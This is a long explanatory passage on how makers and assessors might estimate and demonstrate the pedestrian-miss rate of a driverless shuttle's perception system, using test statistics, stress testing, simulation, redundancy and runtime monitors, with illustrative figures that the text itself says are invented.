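Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Learn from experience*, used this regularity to predict where a pedestrian detector would fail. They drove one route in the English town of Milton Keynes eight times over six months, covering 60 kilometres in total and recording about 70,000 images. For each place they recorded correct detections and errors, meaning missed pedestrians and false alarms. If k of n results at a place were correct, the detector's success rate there follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. This distribution has a mean of (k + 1)/(n + 2) and narrows as results accumulate.

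The car hands control to a human driver in conditions where its detector's success rate is too likely to be below a chosen level. If driving with a failing detector is as bad as a needless handover, the car hands over when that probability exceeds 50 percent. If driving with a failing detector is three times as bad, it hands over when the probability exceeds 25 percent.

Gurău and colleagues compared two versions of the record. One used every earlier result from nearby, so it could mark the difficult stretches before the car set out. The other used only earlier images that looked similar to the current one, such as other night-time images, so it could not be used until the camera had captured the current image. The table gives results for the older of their two detectors, with equal costs and a required success rate of 0.6.

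| | Location only | Location and appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Images in which the car drove itself | 6.6% | 41.3% |
| Images in which it drove itself despite an error | 1.4% | 12.4% |
| Images in which it handed over needlessly | 51.4% | 27.7% |

The detector made an error in about 43 percent of all images. Among images in which the car drove itself, this fell to 21 percent for the version that used only location and 30 percent for the version that also used appearance. When Gurău and colleagues adjusted the two versions so that the car drove itself equally often, the one that used appearance made fewer mistakes of both kinds.

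The records captured permanent features, such as a bicycle rack that the detector kept reporting as a pedestrian. They also captured some lighting problems, because images tend to be too dark at tunnel entrances and too bright at exits. However, a lidar detector supplied the answers treated as correct, so some of the recorded errors were probably the lidar detector's. The advice also changed too often for a human driver to follow. With the newer detector, it stayed the same for only about one metre on average in one setting. A driver can need up to 15 seconds to resume control, and a car at 20 km/h travels 83 metres in that time.

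The driverless shuttle could use such a record to set a lower speed for each difficult stretch. At two encounters an hour, it would meet 10,000 pedestrians a year, or about 33 in each ten-metre section. Thirty-three encounters are enough to reveal a corner where the shuttle misses one person in five. But even if it detected all 33, the same beta formula gives a 17 percent chance that its true success rate there is below 95 percent. Detecting every pedestrian at one corner for a year therefore does not show that the shuttle meets its budget there.

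### Whether scenes that are hard for people are hard for models

How long people need to look at an image is a more direct measure of its difficulty than place and weather, which do not capture everything that makes an image difficult. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) showed people 4,771 pictures of household objects for between 17 milliseconds and ten seconds, each followed by a pattern that disrupted further processing. The viewers then chose the object's name from a list of 50. Seven people saw each picture at each duration, and the picture's *minimum viewing time* is the shortest duration at which at least half of them were right. The pictures that took longest tended to show unusual examples of an object, poor lighting or partial obstruction.

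Nearly 90 percent of the reported performance on these benchmarks comes from pictures that people find easy. On harder ones, the models' accuracy dropped steeply, while people's remained stable. A detector's average score can therefore look excellent because the test set contains few hard images. Mayo and colleagues suspect that labelling removes them, since developers often keep only pictures on which several labellers quickly agree. If the shuttle's makers discard disputed images in this way, they lose some of the images they need to find the conditions in which its perception fails.

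Images that are easy for people can be hard for models. Half of the pictures came from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs people took in their own homes. Models do much worse on it than on ImageNet, but people needed about the same viewing times for both. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) tested people on rotated objects, including some that a neural network had misclassified. With no time limit, people found the task very easy and took two seconds on average. For the shuttle, an unusual pose might be a man crouching in the road to pick up his keys.

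The makers can use viewing times to sort their recordings and report the miss rate separately for easy and hard images. If the detector fails mostly on the hard images, they know to collect more of them. But they still need to test scenes in which a person sees the pedestrian at once.

Mayo and colleagues cropped their pictures around the object, which removed the kind of clutter found on a street. *How hard can it be?* (2017) kept whole scenes and timed how long people took to decide whether each of 11,540 photographs contained a given kind of object. This is closer to the shuttle's task, where the pedestrian may be anywhere in the picture or absent. Timing people is too slow for thousands of hours of video, so researchers also try to calculate difficulty from the image. *Predicting Reaction Time to Comprehend Scenes with Foveated Scene Understanding Maps* (2025) compares one such score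 with the time people took to understand 277 scenes.

### Searching for failures

When there are too many combinations of conditions to test, a program can search for the ones that cause failures. In *adaptive stress testing*, the program disturbs the system's inputs step by step and learns from the results which disturbances bring the system closer to failure. The program is penalized for each unlikely disturbance, and heavily if the test ends without a failure, so it learns to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail.

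In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a lidar system that detects vehicles, tracks them and predicts their paths. They used a physical model of rain to remove, shift or add lidar points in 123 recordings of real driving in clear weather, each 20 seconds long. They counted a failure when the system lost track of a vehicle, misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or predicted a path that ended more than 15 metres from the true one. In a simpler demonstration, the program deleted 15 points from one vehicle at a single moment, which made the system estimate that the vehicle was facing almost the opposite way.

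| Search method | Recordings with a failure, heavy rain | Recordings with a failure, lighter rain |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 51.2% | 31.7% |

Random search and adaptive stress testing had the same number of attempts. In heavy rain, random search missed an existing failure in at least 32 recordings. A tester using only random search would have counted those recordings as passes, and a better search than adaptive stress testing might find failures in still more recordings. A third method found failures in 69.1 percent of recordings by deleting far more of the points on each vehicle, but Delecki and colleagues consider such large disturbances unlikely in real rain.

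A search that finds no failures also covers only the disturbances it can produce. Adding rain to lidar data, for example, cannot reveal that the camera misses people in dark coats. A search doesn't measure how often failures happen either, because it deliberately targets them. The makers can use the results to decide what to fix and what to stage on a test track, but they need a separate estimate of the miss rate and of the undiscovered triggering conditions.

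### Narrowing the ODD

Once the makers know where performance drops, they can improve the detector, add a sensor, slow the shuttle down or exclude the condition from the ODD. To choose between the first two, they can check whether people can find the pedestrians in the recordings from rainy nights. Slowing down is cheaper than either, but it works only if the detector is reliable at some shorter distance. Excluding the condition seems simplest, but if the shuttle doesn't run on wet nights, passengers from the last train will be stranded.

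The shuttle can obey an exclusion only if it can tell that the condition applies, preferably without relying on the perception that fails in that condition. It can use a clock and an almanac to tell whether it is dark, a map to tell whether the street has lamps, and a rain gauge to measure rain. Hoss and colleagues report that the United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping on motorways already requires a system to detect conditions that reduce the range of its sensors.

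A system can also fail to detect the condition it is meant to avoid. Suppose 10 percent of the shuttle's encounters would fall on rainy nights, when it misses one pedestrian in 1,000. The makers exclude rainy nights, but the rain gauge fails to detect rain one time in 100. The remaining misses amount to 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶ per encounter, which is twice the total budget.

Other failures leave no such indication. Vassilev and colleagues describe some of their failures with altered stop signs as lying far outside the ODD, but the car would have to recognise the sign to notice the alteration. An ODD that excludes pedestrians in dark coats has the same problem, since a shuttle that could recognise them would not need the exclusion. Writing such a condition into the ODD changes who is to blame for a collision but does not make a collision less likely.

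The makers can still avoid these failures by excluding a wider set of conditions that the shuttle can observe. If dark coats cause misses only on the unlit stretch, they can exclude that stretch after sunset, though this also rules out all the trips on which the detector would have worked. For partly hidden pedestrians, the town could ban parking near the crossings. Neither measure helps with a failure that can happen anywhere, such as missing a man crouching in daylight. To handle those failures, the makers have to improve perception or make the shuttle drive slowly enough everywhere.

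After narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), developers need new recordings to test the conditions that remain. If they removed the conditions in which the detector happened to do badly, the old recordings will make the rest look safer than they are.

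## Deciding how much testing is enough

Suppose the shuttle drives in its narrowed ODD for a year with a person at the wheel, meets 10,000 pedestrians and misses none of them. Its true miss rate could still be far above the allowed one in two million, because 10,000 encounters are too few for such a rare failure to show up. (The shuttle's numbers are invented, as before.)

### The rule of three

If the true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of getting through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−pn). The makers want the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

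e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After n failure-free trials, the makers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A year of 10,000 failure-free encounters supports a limit of 3 in 10,000, which is 600 times the budget of 5 × 10⁻⁷. To support the budget, the makers need 3 / (5 × 10⁻⁷) = 6 million failure-free encounters. At two encounters an hour, this takes 3 million operating hours, or 600 years for one shuttle and six years for a hundred.

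Counting misses already greatly reduces the testing time needed. If the makers counted only serious injuries, the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour would require 30 million injury-free hours. The same arithmetic works for any kind of failure. According to a University of York post on road testing, claiming an average of 3.85 million kilometres between collisions requires 11.6 million collision-free kilometres, again a factor of three.

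The 95 percent means that if the miss rate were above the limit, a test this long would end without a miss at most 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the shuttle is safe enough. A detector that only just meets the limit has a 95 percent chance of failing the test, and one with a tenth of the allowed miss rate still fails about one time in four. After a single miss, the makers need 9.5 million encounters in total to support the same claim.

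They could cut the testing time from 3 million hours to 100,000 by having colleagues step in front of the shuttle once a minute. But colleagues who know that a shuttle is coming are a poor sample of the public. On the real route, the same fifty commuters may cross every evening in the same coats, so 10,000 encounters may provide much less information than encounters with 10,000 different people. The rule applies only if the trials are independent and match the conditions of use, and if the system stays the same throughout.

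It also requires someone to notice every failure. If the person at the wheel brakes first, nobody knows whether the shuttle would have stopped. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same difficulty for a safety monitor that can overrule a car's driving software. A safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on their model.

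Salako and Muhammad also examine logs that record only that an error occurred, not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. In their invented example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two errors of each kind. If the log recorded only "four errors", an assessor couldn't tell how many were of each kind. They find that even assessors who try to use such data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The shuttle's makers should therefore record needless stops separately from misses, and keep the sensor data for both.

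### Road deaths and driverless miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research organisation RAND Corporation, is the best-known use of this arithmetic. In 2013, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the US. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that some other claims about deaths and injuries would require hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive these distances, and that test driving alone could not provide the evidence before release.

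Ten years later, one fleet has roughly reached the smallest of these distances. Waymo, which appears to have the largest published driverless mileage, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* says the fleet drove 50 million miles in the most recent quarter. At that rate, it would have passed 275 million in early July.

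This does not prove that the cars match human drivers on deaths. The 275 million miles have to be free of fatalities, but Waymo's published tables combine deaths with serious injuries. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Waymo's miles also cover several years of changing software and were driven on city streets, while the national death rate includes motorways and country roads. Kalra and Paddock's point about timing still applies, since Waymo collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers.

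Assessing more frequent harms takes far less driving. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would support a claim that a system is no worse than human drivers. An assessor can learn a good deal about injuries from a fleet this large but remain unsure about deaths.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how many labelled images a direct test of perception alone would need. The estimate starts from Germany's 2019 figure of 250 million kilometres per fatality. It assumes that robots must be 10 to 100 times safer than people, that perception may account for between a tenth and half of the permitted risk, and that every one to ten metres of road yields one useful image. The result is between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion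 images. Labelling the smaller number by hand would have cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's output that year. Several of these factors are guesses, as Gottschalk and colleagues say, but even the lowest estimate would have to be thousands of times too high for the test to be affordable.

### What the makers believed before the test

The rule of three uses only the test result, but the makers may know more about the task. They may have measured the contrast of dark coats, fitted a learning curve and watched people search the recordings. Bayes' theorem lets them combine this knowledge with the test result. They give each possible miss rate a probability before the test (the *prior*), multiply it by the probability of the test result at that miss rate, and rescale the products so that they add up to 1.

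Suppose the earlier work shows that either night-time detection on this route is easy, with a miss rate of 10⁻⁷, or the detector has a hidden weakness and its miss rate is 10⁻⁵. The makers consider the two equally likely, then observe 300,000 encounters without a miss. This result would occur 97 percent of the time if the task is easy and 5 percent of the time if the detector has the weakness, so the probability that the task is easy rises from 50 percent to 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.05), or 95 percent.

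That took 300,000 encounters, a twentieth of the 6 million, because the makers had ruled out every miss rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ before they began. An assessor now proposes a third possibility, a miss rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is four times the budget. A detector with that miss rate would complete 300,000 encounters without a miss 55 percent of the time.

| Miss rate | Chance of 300,000 clean encounters | Probability afterwards, two cases | Probability afterwards, three cases |
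|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 97% | 95% | 62% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 55% | – | 35% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5% | 5% | 3% |

With three equally likely cases, the same record gives only a 62 percent probability that the task is easy. To get back to 95 percent, the makers would need about 1.55 million encounters without a failure. A moderately hard task is more difficult to rule out than a very hard one, because a detector that is only slightly too weak seldom fails during a test.

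Even the 95 percent probability in the two-case version may not be good enough. The average of the two miss rates, weighted by their probabilities, is 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, so the expected number of misses still exceeds the budget. Nearly all of the expected misses come from the 5 percent chance that the detector has the hidden weakness. The town should ask for the expected miss rate as well as the probability that the shuttle meets its target.

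### When people dispute the prior

The makers and the assessor can both calculate correctly and still disagree, because they may start from different prior probabilities, which no experiment determined. *Conservative Bayesian inference* reduces how much they have to agree on. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor only for a limited statement that she can defend, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the miss rate is at most 10⁻⁷." Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the test.

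When the test produces no failures, the worst prior is easy to describe. It puts the 90 percent exactly at 10⁻⁷, with no credit for the chance that the detector is better than that. It puts the other 10 percent just above the budget of 5 × 10⁻⁷, where an inadequate detector is hardest to expose. If θ is the assessor's initial confidence in the goal ε, and p is the limit she wants to establish, her confidence after n clean encounters is at least

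θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

For the shuttle, with a goal of 10⁻⁷ and a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷, this gives:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean encounters needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.9 million |
| 50% | 7.4 million |
| 10% | 12.9 million |

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with Kalra and Paddock's human death rate and a goal one hundred times lower. If the assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the system meets that goal, 69 million fatality-free miles are enough, compared with 275 million under the classical method. If the assessor starts out 10 percent confident, 476 million are needed. The method cannot support a limit below the goal, however long the test, because the assessor has not said how likely such low rates are.

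Failures greatly increase the amount of testing needed. If the shuttle misses one pedestrian during the test, the worst prior becomes one in which a detector that meets the goal is almost perfect, because such a detector would hardly ever have produced the miss. An assessor who starts from 90 percent confidence and rules out miss rates below one in a billion would then need about 14 million encounters with just that one miss, instead of 1.9 million with none. The classical requirement rises only from 6 million to 9.5 million.

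I think the method's main weakness is the 90 percent confidence assumed before testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the record of similar systems, or on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. For example, the shuttle might have a rule that stops it whenever the lidar detects anything larger than a suitcase in its path. That would justify some confidence, but hardly 90 percent if nobody has measured how much laser light a wet black coat reflects. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, one of the method's developers concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on the confidence one can justify beforehand.

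Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different measure. The prior that gives the least confidence that the failure rate is below a limit is not the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, so an assessor who uses one in place of the other will be too optimistic. If the town wants the expected number of misses, the assessor has to search again for the prior that makes that number highest.

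### Conditions nobody has met yet

A longer test gives a more precise estimate of the miss rate under the conditions it includes, but it helps less with conditions that nobody has thought of. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023), a paper from Bosch, separates three kinds of uncertainty: chance, poor knowledge of a model's parameters, and gaps in the model. For the shuttle, the frequency of rain is a parameter, while the model has a gap if nobody has considered that a wedding party might release paper lanterns across the road.

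The makers cannot list the triggering conditions they have never seen, but they can estimate how often new ones will turn up. Suppose the early detector missed one pedestrian in 100. After 20,000 encounters with a person at the wheel, the makers have 200 recorded misses, which they sort by cause, such as glare from a wet road or an umbrella that hid someone's head. Ten of the 200 have a cause that occurred only once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the share of future misses that will have a new cause is

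events of a kind seen once ÷ all events = 10 / 200 = 5%

Ten of the 200 misses have a cause that appears only once in the file. If we removed one miss at random, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that its cause didn't appear among the other 199. The next miss on the road should have a new cause about as often.

The estimate assumes that misses are independent and that conditions stay the same, but conditions change between summer and winter. The makers also have to notice every miss, including any with no obvious cause, and decide which causes count as distinct. If they file "umbrella" and "large umbrella" separately, they will have more causes that occur once and a higher estimate. The estimate is also imprecise. With only ten causes that occur once, its standard error is at least 1.5 percentage points.

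Even so, the figure sets a useful limit on what repairs can achieve. If the makers fixed every known cause perfectly and introduced no new faults, about 5 percent of the original misses would remain, or one miss in 2,000 encounters. That is 1,000 times the budget. To reach the budget by this route, they would have to bring the estimated share down from 5 percent to one miss in 20,000, which means recording 20,000 misses over 2 million encounters. Sorting failures by cause helps the makers decide what to repair, but it does not remove the need for testing on this scale.

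How fast the estimate falls depends on what makes up the remaining 5 percent. Five causes that each produce 1 percent of misses would soon appear in further testing, but a thousand causes that each produce one miss in 20,000 would take much longer to appear, and fixing any one of them would barely help. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls the second case a heavy tail and argues that finding enough of the unknown hazards before release might then cost too much, even if all the evidence on known hazards looks good.

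Requiring only one example of each condition is also a weak standard. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing approach to estimate how much of a system's future use will fall in conditions with fewer than a chosen number of examples. The shuttle's makers could set that number at 300, the minimum needed to claim 99 percent detection in a condition. Most of their wheelchair encounters would then probably count as a blind spot.

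An excess of improbable results can also reveal unknown conditions. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) starts from a statistical model of the known conditions and counts the scenes that are very improbable under that model. If there are more than chance would produce, it adds a new triggering condition to the model. For example, among 1,000 scenes the makers should expect about ten results that their model gives a probability below 1 percent. If they find 40, their list of factors is missing something, and they should look for it in those 40 recordings.

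### Two channels that fail together

Splitting the task between two *channels*, each with its own sensor and software, as Mobileye does, seems to avoid the need for 6 million encounters. The shuttle stops if either channel reports a pedestrian, so it drives on only when both miss her. If their misses are independent, each channel can miss one pedestrian in 1,400 and the pair will still meet the budget. Under Gottschalk and colleagues' formula for this case, each channel needs about 5,200 clean encounters. The makers can test both channels at once, so this takes about half a year.

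As the earlier example of a camera and a lidar showed, the combined miss rate depends on whether the two channels fail independently. If they do, and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000, both miss the same pedestrian at a rate of 10⁻⁶. But if even 1 percent of each channel's misses have a cause that makes both fail, such as a black coat in heavy spray, those shared misses alone occur at a rate of 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵, which is twenty times the budget.

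Gottschalk and colleagues give a general version. If each channel fails with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), the probability that both fail is approximately

ρp + p²

When p is small, even a tiny correlation between channels largely determines the result. In the most favourable case considered for a car, using two independent channels reduces the number of test images needed from 1.5 trillion to 52 million. A correlation of 0.01 between the channels raises it to 37 billion.

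They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and tiny photographs, varying the training data, network design and starting values. The measured correlation between the two networks' errors was much higher, between 0.57 and 0.74. Separate training data reduced it somewhat, but the design and starting values made almost no difference. Adding a penalty for shared errors brought it below 0.3 but cut average accuracy on the letters from 91 to about 72 percent. A gentler penalty raised the accuracy of the pair working together by almost one percentage point.

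Giving the networks different inputs worked better. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. For the shuttle, that correlation would still give a joint miss rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 500 times the budget.

These networks made mistakes on roughly 10 to 35 percent of their images, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Physically different sensors ought to share fewer weaknesses than two views of a digit. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls multiple types of sensor indispensable because cameras are not enough. However, Waymo is defending its own design, and the piece does not report how often two channels miss the same person.

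The shuttle's makers would have to measure the correlation between the two channels' misses themselves, and Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving it is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. This is because the evidence against independence would be an encounter in which both channels miss the pedestrian, which is also a system failure. In 5,200 encounters, each channel would miss about five people, and ten misses are too few to show whether 1 percent of them have a shared cause.

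A second channel is still worth having because it can greatly reduce the miss rate, even when it does not reduce the amount of testing needed to demonstrate safety. The makers can also look for shared causes of failure directly by checking what the lidar recorded when the camera failed. If the lidar detected the pedestrian in all of 300 such cases, they can be 95 percent confident that at most 1 percent of the camera's misses are shared. But if the camera misses once in 1,000 encounters, collecting 300 misses would take 300,000 encounters, and the resulting limit on the rate of shared misses would be the same 10⁻⁵.

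### Simulation and accelerated testing

A simulator can run 6 million encounters without physical trials. Zhao, Salako and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million. Testers can also use simulation to concentrate on difficult scenes, an approach usually called *scenario-based testing*.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that developers cannot yet say when scenario-based tests are sufficient, or how much risk remains afterwards. A team may have tested every scenario on its list, but that coverage does not give it a probability of failure. They compare this problem with older work on software testing, where one study of large IBM systems found that over 60 percent of faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation.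 Finding and fixing many faults of this kind may leave the product about as safe as before. Ordinary driving finds fewer faults, but they tend to be the ones that cause failures most often. They conclude that neither approach is always better.

To get an overall miss rate from chosen scenarios, the makers have to weight each result by its share of real encounters, as with the lit and unlit streets. Suppose half-hidden pedestrians on rainy nights make up one encounter in 1,000. The makers simulate 100,000 of these encounters, and the detector misses 50, or one in 2,000. This condition contributes 0.001 × 0.0005 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the overall miss rate, which uses the whole budget. Collecting that many such encounters on the road would have taken 100 million encounters of all kinds. But if the condition actually makes up one encounter in 300, its contribution is more than three times as large. Simulating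 more encounters cannot correct this error, because the makers have to estimate the share from other data.

The more serious doubt is whether simulated images affect the detector as real ones do. Suppose the simulator does not reproduce how headlight beams scatter in spray, and that scattering causes one miss in 100,000 real encounters. A billion simulated encounters without a miss would not reveal the problem, and the shuttle would still be at twenty times its budget.

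The makers can check the simulator by recreating real encounters in it and comparing the detector's results with those from the real encounters. If 300 comparisons all agree, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the disagreement rate, which is 20,000 times the permitted miss rate. Most disagreements may be harmless, but 300 comparisons cannot establish that either. The 2025 paper reports that there is still no rigorous way to turn a simulator's fidelity into a measure of risk, and offers its own definition of fidelity as a first step. Salako and Muhammad (2026) express a similar reservation about simulations of what would have happened without an intervention, describing them as plausible estimates that may not be definitive.

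For now, I would count a simulated failure against the shuttle once someone has reproduced it on a track, and give simulated successes much less weight. Simulation is also good at showing how the vehicle responds to a missed detection of a given length, because that depends on brakes and geometry, which engineers understand well.

### Software updates and reused recordings

The makers will want to improve the detector during the years it takes to test it. On the strict view in the University of York post, every change to the function or its environment restarts the test. Even Waymo, whose fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter, would then have to keep its software unchanged for about 16 months to collect 275 million miles on one version.

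Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate how much of the old evidence an assessor can keep after a change. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles that supported its claim under a strong prior, and the company then updates it. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99 percent confident needs about 19 million more, and one who is 80 percent confident needs about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the conservative method replaces 90 percent confidence that the new version meets the design goal with the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one. For the shuttle, after its 1.9 million clean encounters, the same formula gives about 600,000 more at 99 percent confidence and 5.1 million at 80 percent. The formula also applies when a vehicle moves to another town.

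The makers can become more confident in an update without any new driving by running the new detector on all the old recordings and comparing it with the previous version, encounter by encounter. This works because the sensor data do not depend on which detector is running until the shuttle reacts to a pedestrian. Recorded driving is much more useful for testing perception than for testing planning, since a planner that chose a different path would have changed what the sensors recorded.

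Reusing recordings can make a detector look safer than it is. Suppose a detector misses three pedestrians in 300,000 recorded encounters, and the developers correct those misses and rerun the test. Even if the detector now misses no one, the result is not evidence that its miss rate is at most 10⁻⁵, because the developers knew which three pedestrians it had to find. It may still miss others like them at the same rate.

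Choosing a version by its test results can mislead a team even if it never looks at the individual failures. Suppose the developers build 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 10⁻⁵, and test each on 300,000 new encounters. Each version has a 5 percent chance of recording no misses by luck, so there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. If the developers release that version and report only its own test, the town will see a clean record that provides very little evidence of safety.

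To avoid this, the town could have an independent assessor keep a set of recordings that the developers never see and tell them only whether each version passed. If they agree in advance on at most 20 attempts, she can divide the permitted 5 percent chance of a false pass equally among them, which allows 0.25 percent for each. Each attempt then requires 6/p clean encounters instead of 3/p. For the shuttle's budget, that means 12 million recorded encounters instead of 6 million, but the same recordings can be used for all 20 versions. Once she shows the developers which pedestrians a version missed, she needs new recordings for the next test.

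## Detecting during operation that a scene is too hard

If the makers can neither forecast nor test how often the shuttle will fail to detect someone, they could have it recognise hard scenes as it meets them. It would drive normally while its perception seemed trustworthy, and slow down, stop or hand over control when it did not. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) lists three responses to a warning: handing control to a less capable but safe system, handing it to a human operator, or entering a fail-safe mode. On the road there are no labels to check the detector against, so a runtime monitor has to infer errors from indirect signs.

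| Monitor | What it measures | What it guarantees | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | The detector's score for its own output | Nothing by itself | Wrong outputs get lower scores |
| Learned failure predictor | Resemblance to earlier failures | Nothing beyond its test results | New failures resemble recorded ones |
| Detector of unfamiliar input | Distance from the training data | Nothing without assumptions about the unfamiliar data | Failures come from inputs that clearly differ from the training data |
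| Consistency check | Disagreement between sensors, or between moments | If two outputs contradict each other, at least one is wrong | At least one output is right |
| Conformal prediction | Errors on a set of labelled data | An average error rate below a chosen limit | New data come from the same source as the labelled data |

### What the shuttle needs from a monitor

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the shuttle's detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a monitor catches 99 percent of these misses in time for the shuttle to stop. The rate of uncaught misses is then 10⁻⁵ per encounter, twenty times the budget of 5 × 10⁻⁷. To meet the budget, the monitor would have to catch 99.95 percent of the misses.

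If the shuttle has two encounters an hour and the monitor also raises a false alarm in 1 percent of them, the shuttle stops needlessly once every 50 hours, which passengers would hardly mind. But the monitor also runs when nobody is near. At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per frame would produce 360 alarms an hour. To keep to one false alarm every 50 hours, the rate would have to be one in 1.8 million frames. The town should ask whether a supplier is quoting its rate per encounter or per frame.

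Needless stops can also injure passengers. If one hard stop in 100,000 seriously injures a standing passenger, a needless hard stop every 50 hours causes an average of 2 × 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour, twice the limit the town set for injuries from missed pedestrians.

The makers would also have to prove that the monitor catches 99.95 percent of the detector's misses. By the rule of three, they would need to record 6,000 misses and show that the monitor caught every one. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 would take 6 million encounters to produce that many misses, and a direct test of the whole system would take just as many. Like a second channel, a monitor can make the shuttle much safer, but it does not shorten the testing needed to prove that the shuttle is safe.

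### Confidence scores and learned failure predictors

The simplest monitor uses the detector's own confidence. This can flag a doubtful detection, but a missed pedestrian may produce no detection to score. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested confidence as a monitor for a lidar detector on nuScenes, a public set of recorded city drives. A frame counted as a failure if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car, which happened in 15 percent of 6,019 test frames.

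They scored each monitor by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good frame. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. Confidence scored 0.436, worse than guessing, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest confidence score in the frame.

Their own monitor is a learned failure predictor, a second network trained on examples of the detector's successes and failures. It uses statistics of the detector's internal signals over several frames, and reached an AUROC of 0.704. To catch 95 percent of failures, it had to flag 76 percent of the good frames. To catch 99 percent, every version had to flag between 92 and 95 percent of the good frames, so a shuttle with this monitor would hardly move. The shuttle's task may be easier, since its monitor can ignore a car missed at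 50 metres, but this result is still far worse than the assumed 99 percent of failures caught with 1 percent false alarms.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, obtained a much stronger result with cameras. Their monitor compares the internal features of YOLOv8, a widely used detector, with the features that DINO, a general-purpose vision network, extracts from the same image. They trained the monitor so that the two sets of features would match when YOLOv8 found every person and differ when it missed someone. The monitor rejects an image if they differ too much.

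On 2,693 everyday photographs, the monitor's AUROC was 0.929. With a threshold set to reject 5 percent of good images, the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the accepted images rose from 64.3 to 84.5 percent. In rain, snow and fog, it rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 percent. It rose from 29.1 to 34.2 percent on average across six unfamiliar kinds of image, mostly artworks but including this weather set. The paper's conclusion also gives 85 percent for unfamiliar images, which contradicts its results.

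On the everyday photographs, the monitor cut the miss rate in accepted images by 57 percent. The shuttle needs a 99.95 percent cut, though everyday photographs include many small and half-hidden people who would not matter to a vehicle.

For tasks such as lane mapping and path planning, an independent assessor could build a competitive monitor without access to the internal signals of the supplier's network. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested monitors on one network that maps lanes and another that plans the car's path. For the lane network, a monitor using internal signals had an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.825 for one using the network's outputs. For the planning network, a monitor using internal signals had an AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.924 for one using the planned path, the driving command and the car's own motion.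 Adding the internal signals brought no statistically clear improvement. Pedestrian detection may differ, because a missed pedestrian can leave no trace in the output.

Failure predictors also depend on which failures their developers have recorded. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) therefore searches a simulator for scenes in which the current monitor is wrong, then retrains the monitor on them. The monitor predicts collisions with a median warning time of 2.8 to 4.2 seconds. The shuttle needs about 2.4 seconds to stop from 20 km/h, so the median warning would be early enough, but half of all warnings leave less time than the median.

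### When unfamiliar input can be detected

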